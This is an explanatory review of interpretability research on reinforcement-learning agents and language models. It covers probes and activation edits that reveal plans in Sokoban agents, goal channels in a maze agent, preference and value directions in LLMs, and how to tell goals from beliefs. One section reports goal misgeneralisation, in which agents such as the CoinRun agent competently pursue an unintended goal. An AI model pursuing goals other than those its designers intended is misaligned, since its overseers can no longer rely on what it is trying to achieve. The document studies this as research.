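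The researchers estimated a separate discount factor for each neuron, and differences between these factors can reveal when a reward will arrive. At the fork, a neuron with γ = 0.9 would encode a value of 9 for going left, and one with γ = 0.5 would encode 5. If a single reward is coming, it must be 10 after one step. In the gamble, a population that also varied in optimism could encode a 50% chance of 20 after one step. Going left in the twin would still produce the same activity as in the fork, since room C also gives a reward of 10 after one step.

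## What has been decoded from the hidden layers of model-free agents?

Lowet and colleagues trained decoders to tell from a mouse's neurons whether a smell predicted a fixed or a variable reward. Researchers can do the same with an artificial network, where they can record every unit and change any of them. This lets them look inside a model-free agent for facts about the environment, not only in its values or choices.

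### Linear probes

A network passes its input through hidden layers, and the numbers that the units in these layers produce are called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen variable from the activations. Researchers train the probe and leave the network as it is. For each possible answer k, the probe learns a list of weights w_k and computes

score_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations. The probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score.

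Suppose an agent has learned to handle many forks with different rooms behind the doors. A sign on the screen shows where each door leads. A probe of the agent's hidden layer correctly predicts what is behind the left-hand door 95% of the time. The agent may have learned this fact, or the probe may have learned to read the sign. To check, researchers can train the same kind of probe on the raw screen, or on a network with random weights, which can pass on much of its input without having learned anything. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025), which probes a network that controls robots, warns that a probe's score may reveal more about the probe than about the network.

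The forks also have to vary in which direction leads to A. If left always led to A, a unit that was active whenever the agent was about to go left would predict A perfectly, even if the network represented nothing about rooms.

A probe that passes these checks still doesn't show that the agent uses the information. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four versions of an agent that plans with a learned model to push a block into position. Probe scores for the state of the task and for the agent's actions each varied by about 0.03 at most across the four versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. Researchers have to change the activations and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match to find out whether it uses what a probe reads.

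### Maps in the memory of blind agents

An early success came from agents that could sense only their own movement, with no camera or touch sensor. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained them to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents received rewards for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, and their network had a general-purpose memory with no built-in map. They reached the goal 95% of the time in houses they had never been in, but almost never did so without memory.

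A linear probe of the memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether the agent's last move had hit something. Ten of the memory's 3,072 units were enough for 96%. The agent could work this out because a forward move that hits a wall covers less distance than usual.

To test whether the memory contained a layout, the researchers copied it from an agent that had finished a trip into a second agent, which then made the same trip. The second agent's paths scored 85% for efficiency, where 100% means always taking the shortest path, compared with 63% for the first agent's. The second agent cut out detours and also did well on the return journey. But second agents given an empty memory, or one from an untrained network, scored only 13 points lower than those given the real memory, so the memory itself seems to account for 13 points of the 22-point improvement.

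Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate decoder network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. They measured the overlap between the drawn and true floor plans as a share of the area that either covered. The average was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. The decoder relied partly on what houses are usually like. For example, if the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often added a parallel wall to make a corridor.

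The maps depended on the goal, because the agent had mainly kept facts about the house that mattered for reaching its target. Decoders could recover where it had been on the way there, but they were less accurate about loops that had led nowhere.

It is unclear how widely this finding applies. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents with a depth camera, which may have had easier ways to solve the task. Blind agents trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest paths there and failed every time in a new house.

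A floor plan also leaves out what actions do. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* uses probes to search OpenVLA's activations for a transition model, which represents how actions change the environment. The paper describes OpenVLA's training as model-free reinforcement learning, but OpenVLA learned by copying recorded demonstrations, so the paper provides little evidence about agents that learn from reward.

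### A puzzle that seems to need planning

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an actor-critic agent on 900,000 of these puzzles. Its network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), keeps a list of numbers for each square of the grid. It updates each list from the lists for that square and its neighbours, using the same weights for every square. In the best-studied version, three layers each keep 32 numbers per square, and the network runs through all three layers three times before every move. The agent is not trained to predict the next state.

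After a billion steps of training, the DRC agent solved 99% of puzzles it had never seen. An agent whose network had built-in machinery for simulating future moves solved 84%. Extra time to compute also helped the DRC agent. When it had to wait up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty puzzles, although the screen did not change during the wait.

Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour like this. But an agent could behave this way by following many learned rules of thumb, and its scores can't rule that out.

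### Reading the next push

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a DRC agent. They guessed that the agent might represent two things about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does

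Each variable has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after it had finished each puzzle. They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from activations at earlier moments. Most squares are labelled "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which counts all five values equally and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

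The probes did far better than probes of the raw puzzle. Each prediction needed only the 32 numbers for its own square, and adding the eight surrounding squares helped very little. When the researchers drew the predictions for a whole board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap.

The routes also developed over time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave its network 15 extra rounds of computation, the probes' scores rose over those rounds. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. In some puzzles the arrows first showed a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. The researchers took this switch as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans, though their evidence at this stage was a set of examples.

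### Changing the plan

To find out whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues designed 25 puzzles in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They reflected and rotated the puzzles to make 200 of each kind. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

The researchers then edited the agent's activations. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its weights for the right direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random lists of numbers of similar size.

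| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often in some cases, and their results varied widely from one random list to another. Edits using the probe's weights did better in every layer, though the gap was only 25 points for box routes in layer 1. The edit gave a direction only for the first square of the long route, and the agent filled in the rest. In the plotted examples, the decoded route changed along with the behaviour.

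Among versions of the agent saved during its first 50 million training steps, those with more readable plans tended to gain more from extra time to think.

### Fifty steps ahead

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on their own DRC agent, using harder puzzles. Their probe for box directions correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

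They also measured how often an edit based on each probe changed the agent's next action as intended. Some edits would have ruined the puzzle, and the agent tended not to follow those. The last column therefore counts a success if any of the alternative edits worked.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
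| Direction in which the agent will next leave a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was right fairly often, but editing the activations it read rarely changed what the agent did. The agent may not use that information, or may use it in a form that the probe's weights don't match.

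Editing the agent's own direction had much less effect here than in the experiments by Bush and colleagues, where edits to the agent's route worked at least 90% of the time. But the tests were quite different. Bush and colleagues kept editing several squares at once in puzzles designed to have two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues edited a single square in a difficult puzzle and left the rest of the plan intact, so the plan for the boxes could override the edit.

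The agent sometimes walked in a circle before touching any box, although it lost 0.1 points for every step. Its decoded plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other puzzles. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The agent had apparently learned to walk around while its network finished the plan.

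In 2024, the researchers doubted that the network compared several plans and picked the best. They could read the critic's value almost perfectly from the whole board, but they found no separate values for alternative plans. They suspected that their probe was just counting the squares the agent would step on, since that count nearly determines the remaining reward. They reported this doubt with low confidence, and later work on the same network partly overturned it.

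### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the network's 96 channels one by one instead of using probes. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers viewed across the whole board. Many channels represented a direction. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

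The researchers called 59 of the channels path channels. Erasing what these had stored from earlier steps reduced the number of puzzles solved by 58%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Edits to the box channels redirected the agent 86% of the time. Edits to the agent channels did so 53% of the time, compared with 21% for the earlier probe of the agent's direction. The researchers think the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

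Because the plan was visible in single channels, they could study the weights that build it. These weights form small grids called kernels, which determine how each square affects its neighbours. Suppose a row has a box on square 1 and a target on square 4. In an idealised version of the process, the network builds the plan as follows:

1. It raises "box right" at square 1, where the box is, and at square 3, from which a push to the right would reach the target.
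2. A forward kernel spreads the activation from square 1 to square 2, because a box pushed right from 1 arrives at 2.
3. A backward kernel spreads the activation from square 3 to square 2, because a box has to pass through 2 to get to 3.
4. The two parts meet, and the channel now shows a push to the right from squares 1, 2 and 3.

Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.

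Walls produce negative numbers, and the same kernels spread these back along a route. In one large puzzle, a route growing backward from the target ran into a wall. The negative numbers erased its last stretch, and a branch from an earlier junction replaced it and reached the box. When the researchers made the numbers at the wall positive, the network kept the bad route and extended it through the wall. They repeated this test on suitable moments from 512 puzzles. The edit prevented the erasure 85% of the time in channels for moves far in the future, but only 49% in channels for moves coming soon, where other processes also remove plans.

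If two routes for a box are open, the hidden layers can represent both at once. Channels for different directions then suppress one another at the box's square until only the strongest stays active. Removing the connections between two of these channels left both routes active. The researchers had looked for this comparison between plans in 2024 but had not found it.

The network's comparison of routes is crude, however. It normally picks the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target sooner. The researchers set up a puzzle with routes of 7 and 13 moves and started the network with both routes two squares from completion. The network chose the 13-move route, whose activation arrived more strongly.

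### A forecast that the agent carries out

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the numbers in the path channels to action values. Targets raise these numbers, obstacles lower them, both effects spread along routes, and the agent acts on the highest number. But an ordinary action value would fall by 0.1 for each extra step, and these numbers don't track the route's length.

These numbers merge facts with goals, as the 9 at the fork does. A high "box right" number at a square depends on the walls and boxes, which are facts about the puzzle, and on the targets, where the rewards are. Moving a wall or a target can change the number, and you can't tell from the number alone which one moved.

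It also describes and directs the agent's behavior more clearly than an action value does. "Box right" is a correct forecast if the agent next pushes a box right from that square, and raising the number can make the agent do so. Similarly, the diary entry "Dentist, Tuesday" predicts where its owner will be on Tuesday, largely because the owner follows it.

On Butlin's account of functions, Q-learning's training history supports reading the 9 as a prediction, while the DRC agent's history supports reading "box right" as an instruction. The DRC agent's training never compared "box right" with later pushes. It strengthened the weights that produce "box right" because the resulting actions brought reward. The plan can still be wrong as a description, since it works only if the pushes are possible and lead to a target.

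The box channels also come closer to passing Ward's test for directive representations. To push a box right, the agent has to stand on its left, and the network computes a route there from wherever the agent is. One state of these channels can therefore bring about the same outcome through different movements. The channels fit less well with her other requirement, that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome, because the strongest direction completely overrides the others.

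The kernels are closer to plain facts. A box pushed right moves one square to the right in every puzzle, wherever the targets are, and the same kernel applies at every square. The network learned this part of a transition model from rewards alone. But the kernels don't produce a picture of the next board, and their preference for straight routes isn't a fact about Sokoban, since a box moves just as easily after a turn.

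Unlike the Q-learner at the fork, this agent can change its plan without going through the whole route again, because its network rebuilds the plan from what is on the screen. In examples from Bush and colleagues, the decoded plan changed when walls appeared or disappeared in the middle of a puzzle. But none of these experiments changed what earns a reward, so they don't show that the agent could plan for a different goal.

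### Other agents and games

Most of this evidence comes from one puzzle and one family of networks. The DRC has a separate place in its memory for every square, which makes a map-like plan easy for the network to store and for researchers to find. An agent with a differently organised memory might plan in another way or not at all. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC networks from different random starting weights and found similar channels and kernels in each, so the result wasn't specific to one training run.

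Evidence from other architectures and games is more limited. Taufeeque and colleagues could also read box directions from a ResNet, a network without memory, with an F1 score of 84.5%. The ResNet computed its plan afresh at every step, so waiting did not improve the plan. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a ResNet and in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

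Studies have found look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero and human-like chess concepts in AlphaZero. Both networks learned from the results of a search that used the rules of the game, so they can't show what an agent learns without a model.

Even the Sokoban network is only partly understood. Researchers found no clear meaning for 21 of its 96 channels. They also can't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes makes the agent choose a worse plan.

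In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether language-model agents could rediscover the findings about planning. They gave a group of these agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it formed plans, without showing them the original paper or letting them search the web. On average, the group recovered 8.3 of the 11 findings on Du and Chung's list. It did best at decoding and worse at interventions, and it missed the Sokoban agent's search from both ends. This is weaker evidence than an independent replication, because Chung also worked on the original study and the language models may have seen the published paper in their training.

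Other AI research systems recovered only 6–19% of the findings. Judging from their records, they seem to have chosen unsuitable variables to probe early on, which limited all their later work. Bush and colleagues started with a good guess about what a Sokoban plan would look like, but it is much harder to know which variables to try for a robot or a language model.

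## Where would a goal be found in each kind of network?

When researchers edited the plans of Sokoban agents, boxes took different routes to the same kind of target. Anyone who wants to change what an agent is trying to achieve has to know where in the network the goal is. Some architectures have a place for it by design:

| Architecture | Where the goal should be | Edit that should change only the goal | What may still depend on the old goal |
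|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based planner | Reward model | Set the reward for leaving A to 0 | Stored values, and transitions that are right only for the old rewards |
| Successor features | Reward weights | Raise the weight of water | The policy behind the predicted visits |
| Goal-conditioned agent | Goal input and its encoder | Replace "reach A" with "reach B" | Behaviour, if the agent partly ignores its goal input |
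| Q-network or policy network | No dedicated place | None known in advance | All the values, or the whole policy |

Editing the planner's reward model doesn't change its transition model, but if the planner keeps learning, its next visit to A will restore the 10.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also points out that when the two parts are separate, repairing one can make a fault in the other more harmful. Suppose a planner's reward model wrongly gives 20 for leaving B, and its transition model has the doors swapped. The planner goes left, expecting to reach B, but ends up in A and collects 10. If engineers correct only the transition model, the planner goes right, reaches B and collects 5.

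With successor features, changing a weight leaves the agent's predictions as they were, along with any trace of the old policy in them.

A goal-conditioned agent is the easiest to redirect because its goal can be changed at the input, without editing the network. Separate inputs also let researchers test the effect of each one more cleanly. When Sakib and colleagues supplied the same kind of exact position code to one input or the other, success was 39.6 percentage points higher when the code gave the agent's own position than when it gave the goal's. Inside the network, goals and facts are less reliably separated. The code for goal A may also contain the fact that the left-hand door leads there, so editing the code could change that fact as well as the goal.

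A Q-learner has no such place. If the reward in B became 10 and the reward in A became 5, all four entries in the fork's table would have to change. The new entries for leaving A and B are the new rewards. To work out the entries for S, someone editing the table also has to know where the doors lead, which the table doesn't show. In a deep Q-network, the same weights affect many values, so even a correct list of new values wouldn't show which weights to change.

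One can instead reconstruct the goal outside the network. *IR³* (2026) fits a reward function to a trained language model, then breaks each reward score into contributions from separate features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. This could reveal that the model is pursuing something its designers didn't intend. But the reconstructed reward is separate from the language model, so finding a feature in it doesn't locate that feature in the model.

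### A goal that never varied

Suppose an agent has trained only on forks where leaving A gives 10 and leaving B gives 5. Its activations depend on its weights and on what is on the screen. The reward was the same in every run, so no activation needs to vary with it. The goal is in the weights, in the sense that training with different rewards would have produced different weights.

To find a feature for "A is the better room", researchers need to train a probe on some examples where A is better and some where B is. Here A is better in every example, so a probe that always outputs "A" is right every time, even on an untrained network. Comparing this agent with one trained on the opposite rewards doesn't solve the problem. The two networks may also differ because of their random starting weights and the experience they collected, and a probe could use any of these differences to tell them apart.

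The goal still affects how a network groups states, and the effect depends on the learning method. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares two networks trained on a maze with six left-or-right choices, one with DQN and the other with PPO, a common policy-gradient method with a critic. The networks had the same layers up to their outputs, and both solved the maze. The researchers then measured how similar the activations were for different pairs of states.

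DQN gave similar activations to states that are equivalent once we relabel the actions. The fork and its mirror image are equivalent because each has one door worth 9 and one worth 4.5. PPO gave similar activations to states with the same best action, so it would tend to separate the fork from its mirror image. In the maze, only 5% of the pairs of states that shared a best action were also equivalent under relabelling. A third method, which learns values but collects its data as PPO does, resembled DQN, so the way of collecting data doesn't explain the difference.

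In this maze, equivalent states also have the same value, so DQN may have grouped states only by value. Either way, the goal has affected which states the network represents similarly, but it hasn't produced a feature that someone could edit to give the agent a different goal.

### Capable agents with the wrong goal

When the reward never varies, several goals may fit the training equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies goal misgeneralisation, in which agents remain capable in a new environment but get little reward there because they appear to pursue something else.

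Their best-known example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually avoided the obstacles, ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made this much less common.

In another game, the agent used keys to open chests and got a reward only for the chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

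To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compared whether an agent's path was better explained by heading for some square or by following a simple rule with no goal. In a small grid, an agent that reliably went to where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while one that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point had a 7% probability.

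A single network can also contain more than one substitute goal. The critic in the CoinRun actor-critic agent gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going right and passed through it in all 114 cases. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

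More varied training can help. Regret is the gap between an agent's return and the best possible return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that an agent can have the wrong goal even if its average return is close to the highest possible, but not if its worst expected regret is close to the lowest possible. In grid worlds, training methods based on regret were more robust than training on random levels, though they didn't always find a policy that met this condition.

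Researchers can also measure an unintended goal from an agent's behavior. Brown and Young scored each object in their mazes based on an agent's choices. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs left out of the calculation. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects they never had to choose between in training. But the scores don't show what inside the network produces those preferences.

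### The cheese channels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for the goal inside one agent's network, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 area at the top right of the maze, and reaching it gave a reward of 10.

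When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close to the place where the routes split, even when that distance was measured in a straight line through walls. This suggests that seeing cheese nearby makes the agent more likely to pursue it.

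A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. The researchers found 11 channels with high activations at the location of the cheese. If these channels affect behaviour only through that location, replacing their activations with those from another maze should not change the agent's behaviour when the cheese is in the same place. At the square where the routes split, this replacement changed the agent's most likely action in 11% of cases across 200 mazes. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the action changed in 40% of cases. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly but not entirely through the location of the cheese.

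A broader test gave weaker results. Across every open square in 30 mazes, replacing the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26% when its location was random. Replacing 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.60% and 0.54%, respectively. These averages may be small even if the probabilities changed a lot at a few important squares.

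The researchers then set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This didn't work everywhere, and it worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the top-right corner.

To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step toward a chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, the mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of responding to cheese that the researchers didn't find.

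They also calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent there, but subtracting it had no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector made the agent ignore the cheese and head for the corner.

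### A new goal or a false belief?

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal. The edited agent may go to the marked square because it has a new goal of reaching that square, or because its goal is still to reach the cheese and it now has a false belief about where the cheese is. Similarly, if someone moves a restaurant's pin on your phone's map, you will walk to the wrong street even though you still want to eat at that restaurant.

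Both explanations predict the experiment's main results. The agent would go to the marked square whether it had a new target or mistook the square for the location of the cheese. In either case, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere would redirect the agent.

Some of the evidence fits a false belief better than a loss of interest in cheese. The channels follow the position of an object in the image. In several mazes, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect on behaviour as hiding the cheese, though in at least one maze it didn't. A vector calculated in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A vector that reduced the agent's general interest in cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was.

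But this doesn't rule out a representation of the target, because the cheese was the target throughout training, so hiding the cheese also removes the target. A channel that marks where the cheese is would look the same in all of these mazes as one that marks where to go.

On Millikan's account, the mark could represent both the cheese's location and the goal of reaching it, like the nectar's location on a bee's inner map, if the rest of the network used the mark only to move toward the cheese. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that studies like this one identify what a network represents without analysing the algorithm it has learned. We would need that analysis to know how the network uses the mark.

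### Crossing layouts with rewards

To separate a goal from a belief about the layout, researchers can train an agent in environments where the two vary independently. At the fork, left can lead to A or B, with right leading to the other room. Either room can pay 10, with the other paying 5. A sign shows where the doors lead, and a coloured light shows which room pays more. The agent trains on all four combinations:

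| Left leads to | Room that pays 10 | Best door | Q(S,left) | What a goal feature should show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Left | 9 | A |
| A | B | Right | 4.5 | B |
| B | A | Right | 4.5 | A |
| B | B | Left | 9 | B |

A goal feature should change with the second column and not with the first. A layout feature should do the opposite. The best door and the action value depend on both columns, so a feature that tracks the best door or the action value isn't a goal feature. The state value of S can't distinguish the rows, because the best available return is 9 in all of them.

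All four rows are necessary because, if left always led to A, a feature for "A is the better room" would match a feature for "go left" in every run.

After finding a candidate feature, researchers should edit it. Suppose they change it from A to B while A still gives a reward of 10. If the feature represents the goal, the agent should now go to B, which means going right in the first row and left in the third. If it instead represents "go right", the agent would go right in both.

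But editing the agent's belief about the layout would also reverse its choice in every row. In the first row, an agent that wants A but believes the doors have been swapped goes right, just like an agent that wants B. The choice of door alone is therefore not enough to tell a new goal from a false belief.

Adding a passage between A and B solves this. Suppose the agent also trains with the passage, which takes one step and gives no reward. In the first row, an agent with the new goal goes right to B and leaves from there. An agent with the false belief also arrives in B, but its goal is still A. If it recognises where it is, it takes the passage, because leaving from A is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 5 for leaving from B. The passage makes the right-hand door worth 8.1 in the first row, but left is still the better choice for an unedited agent.

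The same idea would work in the cheese maze. Each maze would contain both cheese and an apple in varying positions, and a light would show which one gives a reward. A channel that still marks the cheese's location when the apple becomes the target represents a fact about the environment. If it switches to marking the apple's location, it represents the place to go, which depends on both the layout and the reward. A feature for the goal itself would indicate which object is the target, regardless of where the two objects are. Mini and colleagues' 11 channels could be either of the first two types.

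The test requires a lot of training because ten layouts and ten reward functions make 100 combinations, and the agent needs enough practice to handle them. Researchers can at least keep some combinations out of the probe's training data and check whether the probe still works on them.

A more serious limitation is that the test can't be used on an agent already trained on only one reward. Researchers have to train a new agent, with the coloured light as a goal input. Training with a varying reward also encourages the new agent to represent the reward separately, so finding a goal feature in it wouldn't show that the original agent had one.

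The test can mislead in other ways:

- The probe may only be reading the light. Researchers can check this by indicating the reward in a different way, for example with a written word, and seeing whether the same feature responds.
- The network may have memorised the right door for each combination. It would then choose perfectly without having a separate goal feature, so failing to find one doesn't show that the agent has no goal.
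- A feature for "A pays 10" may still be a belief, because it can be true or false. To separate this belief from a desire, researchers would also have to vary what is in each room independently of what the agent is rewarded for. A feature for wanting food should stay the same when the food moves from A to B.

### Preferences in a language model

Language models make part of this test easier, because a prompt can change what a model prefers without retraining. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used this to look for a representation of preference in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They offered each model two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000 and recorded which it chose. Following *Utility Engineering* (2025), which looks for consistent values in a model's choices, they gave each task a score that best explained those choices.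 They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations.

On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. To test whether this direction in the activations affected choices, the researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from the activations for the other. Gemma chose the first task between about 1% and 99% of the time, depending on the sign and strength of the edit. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

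Several experiments held the task fixed and changed the preference. In one, the prompt described a character in ten sentences, and only the sentence about the character's interests changed. In comparisons between a character who liked a topic and one who disliked it, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. In another experiment, the prompt said that the model loved or hated cheese, and the task was something such as a maths problem about cheese. The correlation between changes in the probe's score and changes in the model's choices was 0.86.

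The researchers also told Gemma to play an evil character. Normally the probe scored harmful responses an average of 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. For the evil character, it scored them 1.15 points higher. A probe trained on a separate model that encodes the content of text still scored the harmful responses lower. This suggests that Gemma's activations contained information about the character's preferences that wasn't just a description of the response.

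This is the strongest evidence here for a feature that follows what a network favours. But the feature also changes when the task changes but the character doesn't. In the crossed test, it would behave more like the column for Q(S,left) than the one for the goal. It represents how much the model favours a particular option, which depends on both the option and the model's preferences. As with the coloured light, the preference also appears in the prompt, so the researchers can't vary the model's evaluation alone.

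The same kind of edit didn't control Qwen's choices. The clear reversal for the evil character appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations at the end of the response. Gilg and colleagues also found several unrelated directions that predicted preferences, so they don't claim theirs is the only one.

### When "good" and "true" share a direction

A feature for value may not be separate from one for facts. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed 175 statements about values. They found the direction in which its activations varied most, which also predicted its answers well. They calculated another direction for judging true and false statements about the order of letters in the alphabet. The positions of the statements along the two directions correlated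 at 0.995.

Pushing the activations along the first direction changed the model's judgments of both value and fact. When the push was toward a wrong answer, the model often generated made-up reasons for it. In one case, its output placed "ice" before "house" alphabetically on the grounds that "i" comes before "h".

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model represents what is good and what is true along a shared direction. The direction may instead mainly represent agreement, since both tasks required the model to accept or reject a statement. However, they also tested it on choices between single words, where it affected pairs such as "positive" and "negative" but not neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". Either way, editing this direction to change a model's values could also change which facts the model accepts. Gilg and colleagues' preference probe likewise gave different scores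 to true and false statements.

### Predictions of success

Other studies have found features that predict whether a model will succeed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning problems in its prompt. They found features that closely matched the errors used to update values, and editing those features affected how the model computed action values.

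Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for what they call value neurons in language models, including some trained with reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. They trained a probe to predict, before the model began its answer, whether the answer would be correct. Less than 1% of the units in a layer were enough for this. When the researchers set the top 1% of these units to zero in one layer at a time, accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. When they set random units to zero instead, accuracy was 74.6%. In a separate comparison, setting the top units to zero had little effect on recalling facts.

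"Value" here means the expected chance of a correct answer, which is a prediction under one fixed reward. The edit made the model worse at maths but didn't make it aim for something else, which an edit to a goal should do. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the units they chose may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations.

Similar predictions exist in networks that never learned from reward. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) studied robot policies trained to copy demonstrations. Given two moments from the same task and time step, a probe identified the one with the better outcome about 92% of the time. On one task, using the probe to help choose among possible movements raised success from 26.7% to 44.3%, though the selection procedure also tried each movement in a simulator and used the simulator's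 rewards. Predictions from general image models, which do not control robots, were almost as good as those from the robot policies. Much of the signal may therefore reflect facts about the scene, such as how close a plate is to where it should be.

### The goal square on a decoded map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closest to the cheese maze. In it, Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text description of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square. A small nonlinear probe decoded what was in each square from the model's activations before it began reasoning, with about 70% accuracy. The probe was much better at finding the agent and the goal than at finding walls, although it often marked several squares around the correct one.

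The researchers then compared the agent's moves with the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal according to the map. Among moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were optimal according to the map. Many of the agent's mistakes could therefore come from a false belief about where things were, while its goal stayed the same. This is only indirect evidence, because some errors in the map may come from the probe rather than the agent.

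The "goal" that the probe decodes is the location of a square, like the location of the cheese in Mini and colleagues' channels. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was elsewhere. This changed the model's actions only when they replaced activations in all layers at once. Even a successful edit of this kind could have changed the model's representation of where the goal square was without changing its aim of reaching it.

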